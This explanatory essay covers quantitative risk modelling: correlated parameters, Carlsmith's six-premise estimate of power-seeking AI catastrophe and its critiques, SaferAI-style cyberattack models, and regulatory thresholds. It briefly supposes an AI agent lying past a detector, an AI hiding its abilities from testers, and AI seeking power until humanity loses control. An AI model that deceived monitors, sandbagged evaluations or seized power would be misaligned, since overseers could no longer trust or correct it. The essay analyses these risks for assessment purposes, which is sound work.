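The shape of each distribution is also a judgment. For costs and other quantities, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, which has a fixed minimum and maximum. The simulation therefore never produces a loss above that maximum. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, has no maximum, so it can give a much higher average from similar-looking inputs.

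### Ten lies and one detector

The simulation must also account for which events tend to happen together. The earlier 97 percent chance of catching at least one of ten lies is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, which is correct only if the catches are independent.

Now suppose nobody knows whether the detector works on this AI agent. There is a one-in-three chance that it catches 90 percent of the agent's lies, and otherwise it catches none. Its average detection rate is still 30 percent. But it can catch a lie only if it works, so the chance of catching at least one of ten lies is ⅓ × (1 − 0.1¹⁰), or about 33 percent.

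Uncertainty about the detection rate changes the estimate less when the range is narrower. If the rate is equally likely to be 10, 30 or 50 percent, the chances of catching at least one of ten lies are 65, 97 and 99.9 percent. These average 87 percent, compared with 97 percent if the rate is known to be 30 percent.

A simulation gives these answers only if it draws the detection rate once per run and uses it for all ten lies. If it draws a new rate for each lie, the high and low draws average out, and the answer is 97 percent in every case. This mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet, and the output looks normal.

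In the all-or-nothing case, the company could learn a lot by planting a single lie. If the detector catches it, the detector works. If the detector misses it, the chance that the detector works falls from 33 to 5 percent.

### Six uncertain factors

Parameters can also be correlated. Suppose a risk model multiplies six quantities, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the cost of an attack, and the median result is $1 million. Each quantity has a lognormal 90 percent range whose top is ten times its bottom.

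If the six are independent, high values of some partly cancel low values of others, and the range for the product is √6, or about 2.4, orders of magnitude wide. If a single fact, such as how capable the attackers' AI is, pushes them all up or down together, nothing cancels and the range is six orders wide. For *n* factors with ranges *w* orders wide, and a correlation *r* between the logarithms of every pair, the formula is

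width = *w* × √(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

| Assumption | 90 percent range of the product | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | $60,000 to $17 million | 2.4 |
| Correlation of 0.3 between every pair | $12,000 to $86 million | 3.9 |
| All six move together | $1,000 to $1 billion | 6 |
| Independent, but each stated range holds the truth only half the time | about $1,000 to $1 billion | 6 |

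The last row uses the hit rate that psychologists have often found for 90 percent ranges. At that rate, each range needs to be 2.4 times as wide, which widens the combined range as much as making all the factors move together.

The average also rises further above the median. With independent factors and accurate ranges, it is $4.3 million, about 4.3 times the median. In the last row it is more than $6 billion, and half of that comes from results that occur about once in 70,000 draws. A simulation with 10,000 draws would usually contain none of these results, so its average would be much smaller. The $6 billion figure isn't reliable either, because it depends on the far tail of a distribution whose shape the modeller chose for convenience.

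### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Roughly, the premises are that people become able to build AI systems that plan and understand the world well enough to be dangerous, that they have strong incentives to do so, that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, that some of the systems seek power in very harmful ways, that humanity permanently loses control to them, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 percent, the same as if each probability were about 61 percent.

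When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, his risk estimate ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. Sampling from distributions narrowed this range somewhat, but he warned that it missed some correlations. He wrote the report in 2021 and raised his estimate to more than 10 percent a year later, according to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. The new estimate was double his original one but well within the range he had already given.

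Some readers thought that even 10 percent was far too low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suspected the "multiple-stage fallacy", which means splitting an event into so many steps that a small final probability becomes almost inevitable. People tend to avoid probabilities near 100 percent, and six cautious estimates of 60 percent multiply to 5 percent. They may also forget to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones have happened. If five steps towards disaster have already occurred, the sixth is probably more than 60 percent likely. If the estimates instead rise with each step, from 60 to 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 percent, they multiply to 19 percent.

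A chain of premises also leaves out disasters that skip a step. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used a shorter version of the argument with three premises. He gave them 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent, and thought this was a little low, partly because some catastrophes wouldn't fit all three. Carlsmith suggested examples in his reply, such as somebody deploying a dangerous system by accident, or building one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive.

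Carlsmith's answer to the three-premise version was also about 5 percent, so most of the gap between him and Soares comes from their disagreement about AI rather than the number of steps. But this test is imperfect, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and doubted that the shorter version did much to remove his biases.

*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a related objection, that the argument is framed around how humanity might avoid a catastrophe when it should be framed around how humanity could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. If reaching safety takes six steps and each has a 60 percent chance of success, the probability of failure is about 95 percent. Someone who assigns 60 percent to every step therefore gets a risk of about 5 percent if catastrophe requires all six steps, but about 95 percent if safety requires them.

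Carlsmith replied to critics that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how many things it requires, and that he didn't think giving up on decomposition was the solution. He accepted that using fewer premises doesn't deal with disasters that bypass one of them. An estimator could check for omissions by writing out two chains, one to catastrophe and one to safety, and adding their probabilities. If the total is 10 percent instead of 100, at least one chain is missing something.

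### Which average to use

In 2022, for an essay contest on AI forecasts, a health economist turned a version of Carlsmith's six steps into a survey. Forty-two people from online forums about AI risk and related subjects answered it. Each of 5,000 simulated runs picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. The economist gave a headline estimate of 1.6 percent for the risk and better than even odds that it is below 3 percent.

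Most of the respondents gave estimates much higher than 1.6 percent. The economist argued that intuition had misled them, because one very low answer makes the whole product very low, and even multiplying by 100 percent can't raise it.

Readers objected to using the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 1.6 percent, when the ordinary mean of the same runs was 9.65 percent. One reader imagined a fair coin that decides which of two other coins to toss, one with a 99 percent chance of heads and the other with a 1 percent chance. The ordinary mean gives the correct chance of heads, 50 percent, but the geometric mean of the probabilities gives 10 percent for heads and 10 percent for tails.

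The economist had used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives the correct 50 percent here, but the reader had another example where it fails. You win if a fair coin and a second coin both land heads, and the second coin is equally likely to have a 2 percent or a 98 percent chance of heads. Your chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent, which averages to 25 percent, but the economist's method gives 9 percent. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth $5 on average, but someone who believed the 9 percent would turn it down.

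The geometric mean of the odds has a better claim when several people forecast the same event. One of its defenders pointed to two large comparisons in which it had beaten the ordinary mean. But that is an argument for pooling each person's final answer, and the simulation had mixed up different people's answers to different steps. The economist also calculated the results with each person's answers kept together:

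| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Missing answers may account for some of the difference. The rest probably comes from people who were pessimistic about several steps at once, since mixing their answers with other people's makes very high products rarer. In an extreme case, one person gives 10 percent for each of six steps and another gives 99 percent. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If the computer instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the average product falls to 2.6 percent.

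### Uncertainty about a probability

A group of modellers later built an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument that includes both the probability of catastrophe and how much that probability varies from expert to expert. They fitted a distribution to the answers Carlsmith's reviewers gave for each premise. The reviewers' median estimate of the total risk was 9.15 percent, and the fitted distributions imply that about one expert in ten would put it above 17 percent and one in twenty above 27 percent.

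The modellers then kept Carlsmith's figures in the middle and widened the distributions around them. The median risk dropped from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, but the mean hardly changed. For two uncertain numbers *x* and *y*,

E[*xy*] = E[*x*] × E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, which is zero if the numbers are independent. The mean of the product then depends only on the means of the factors, however wide their ranges are. If the modellers had written the argument as a chain of steps to safety, the same widening would have raised the median risk. Being less sure of an argument is no reason to think the world is safer.

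The economist borrowed the method from a paper on why people have never detected aliens, where it works well. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are 10 billion civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but there is a 50 percent chance of none, which is the outcome the paper set out to explain. For an AI catastrophe, however, people want to know the chance that it happens, which is the mean probability across the draws.

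The spread around the mean still matters for deciding what to investigate. The economist compared a house with a 10 percent yearly risk of fire to one whose risk is either 1 or 50 percent, depending on who did the wiring. The second owner should first call an electrician. For AI, though, the spread measures disagreement between experts. If they all share a false assumption, the spread will be narrow and the estimate will still be wrong.

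### Can a simulation justify confidence?

In each simulation run of their cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues take every parameter from the same expert, so a pessimist's answers stay together. They acknowledge that an argument with many parts can be doubtful even if each part looks solid. For example, ten independent claims that are each 90 percent likely have only a 35 percent chance of all being true. But they believe that ranges and simulation allow them to "make top-level claims with high confidence", such as being 90 percent sure that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

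A total can be about right even when some of its inputs are wrong. In the six-factor example, if the factors are independent and the ranges are accurate, the modeller can be 95 percent confident that the result exceeds $60,000. But if the factors are positively correlated, or the stated ranges contain the true values only half the time, the result falls below $60,000 about one time in four. A simulation that assumes independence and accurate ranges would report 95 percent in all these cases, so confidence in its output can't be better justified than confidence in its inputs.

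Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as independent, although more people will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little, giving 100 attacks with a 2 percent success rate, or a lot, giving 400 attacks with a 10 percent success rate. The expected number of successful attacks is 21, the average of 2 and 40. Multiplying the average number of attacks by the average success rate gives only 15.

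A reader of SaferAI's summary of the work also criticised the fixed structure. The reader argued that attempts would rise sharply if an attack became very profitable, but that companies losing too much money would improve their defences and attackers would run out of easy targets. The reader thought that these effects mattered more than precise answers to narrow questions, and that experts would do better if asked directly for the total damage. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, the reader argued, the organisers' choice of structure is hiding the disagreement.

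SaferAI replied that its experts had found narrow questions easier to answer. When a question is broad, two experts may disagree only because they are imagining different attacks. Separate steps also show where the risk comes from, so defenders know what to fix. SaferAI could link the parameters using copulas, formulas that make quantities move together without changing the range of each one. But experts would then have to guess the strength of every link, and bad guesses might do more harm than assuming the parameters are independent. SaferAI conceded that the fixed structure was probably the biggest drawback, and that it didn't know whether narrow questions were still better once the answers were multiplied together.

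This is a good reason to build the model, but not to be highly confident in its total. SaferAI warns in its summary against basing decisions directly on the estimates without further validation, and it had not yet compared them with real incidents. It would also like to ask experts to estimate the total and compare their answers with the simulation's result. If the experts estimated $50 million and the simulation produced $500 million, the modellers would at least know that something was wrong.

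### The chance that the model is wrong

Every draw in a simulation uses the same model, so the spread of results leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg proposed including it by splitting the probability of an event *X* in two:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | model right) × P(model right) + P(*X* | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

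Suppose a model estimates the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the yearly chance is one in a thousand. The combined estimate is about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the model is wrong, so refining the model's own parameters would barely change the total.

Model error matters less when the estimate is already large. The company's reviewer may read only the reports that the monitor flags, in which case the expected loss is $1.4 million a year instead of $700,000. If the analyst puts the chance of this at 10 percent, the expected loss rises only to $770,000.

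AI risk models can contain a much worse error if an AI system has hidden its abilities from testers. Suppose a model gives expected damage of $100 million a year if the tests are right, but there is a 10 percent chance that they are wrong and the figure is $5 billion. The overall expected damage is then $590 million a year, of which $500 million comes from the 10 percent chance that the tests are wrong. A modeller can put that probability into Ord and his co-authors' formula but has to estimate it some other way.

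The interactive version of Carlsmith's argument similarly lets users give some weight to "outside view" arguments, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe came true. If the six premises give 5 percent, the outside view gives 1 percent and the weights are equal, the combined estimate is 3 percent. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, but there is no data to test whether they were right.

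### Finding the parameter most worth measuring

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result depends on each input. The simplest kind moves one parameter from the bottom of its range to the top and leaves the others at their central values. Here is one for the company, with the number of false claims and the cost of a break-in now uncertain too:

| Parameter | Range | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
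| Cost of a break-in | $10,000 to $100 million | $7,000 to $70 million |
| Chance that a claim missed by both checks leads to a break-in | 3 to 22% | $210,000 to $1.5 million |
| False claims per year | 10 to 40 | $350,000 to $1.4 million |
| Monitor's detection rate | 7 to 71% | $930,000 to $290,000 |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 30 to 70% | $420,000 to $980,000 |

If the parameters are independent and roughly lognormal, the 90 percent range for the loss is about 4.2 orders of magnitude wide. Learning the exact detection rate would barely narrow it, while learning the exact cost of a break-in would cut it to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Murray and colleagues expect a similar pattern in their own models, at least at first, because a quantity such as damage has no upper limit, while a probability can't exceed 1.

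Narrowing even the widest range is worth paying for only if it could change a decision, such as whether to buy the new monitor. At $1 million per break-in, buying is a mistake only if the old monitor catches more than 65 percent of false claims, and the analyst's distribution gives that about an 8 percent chance. In those cases, not buying would save the company a little over $90,000 a year on average, so knowing the detection rate is worth about $8,000 a year.

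The same calculation for the cost of a break-in, with the old monitor's detection rate at 30 percent, gives about $34,000 a year. The cost accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the total, but this figure is only about four times the previous one because, across most of its range, the cost is high enough that the company would buy the new monitor anyway.

In the economist's survey, low-risk and high-risk runs differed most in whether people could stop an AI system that had begun to seek power. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the others gave roughly even odds. A researcher choosing what to study next could reasonably start there. But a sensitivity analysis can only rank parameters by the ranges assigned to them. A parameter with a fixed value, like algorithmic progress in Cotra's forecast, gets a sensitivity of zero, even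 if it is the worst estimate in the model.

### Comparing the result with a threshold

Some regulators set numerical limits on risk. Murray and colleagues write that under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Murray and colleagues would like regulators or AI developers to set similar limits for AI and use risk models to check whether they are met.

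Suppose a regulator allows at most a 5 percent chance that annual damage will exceed a certain amount, and a company submits the six-factor model with its median of $1 million.

| Assumption | Chance of exceeding $20 million | Chance of exceeding $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 4% | almost 0% |
| Correlation of 0.3 between every pair | 13% | 0.3% |
| All six move together | 24% | 4% |
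| Independent, but each stated range holds the truth only half the time | 24% | 3% |

With a $20 million limit, the company passes only if the factors are independent and its ranges are accurate. Unless it has evidence for both, its estimate is too uncertain to show whether it meets the limit, so the regulator has to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. With a $2 billion limit, the company passes in every row, so the regulator doesn't need to know which assumption is right.

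A limit usually covers a whole class of risks, while the model covers one scenario, so a real comparison also requires estimating the scenario's share of that class. If the limit on all AI-enabled cybercrime is $10 billion, and the modellers think their scenario represents a tenth of it, the limit for the scenario is $1 billion. The tenth is also a guess and needs a range like any other parameter. If it could be anywhere from 3 to 30 percent, the limit for the scenario could be from $300 million to $3 billion.

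A very uncertain risk estimate can still be good enough if its whole range is far from the highest tolerable risk. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave a risk of existential catastrophe between about 1 and 40 percent. Someone who accepted those inputs, and would tolerate a risk of at most one in a thousand, would find the risk too high whether the better estimate was 5 or 10 percent.
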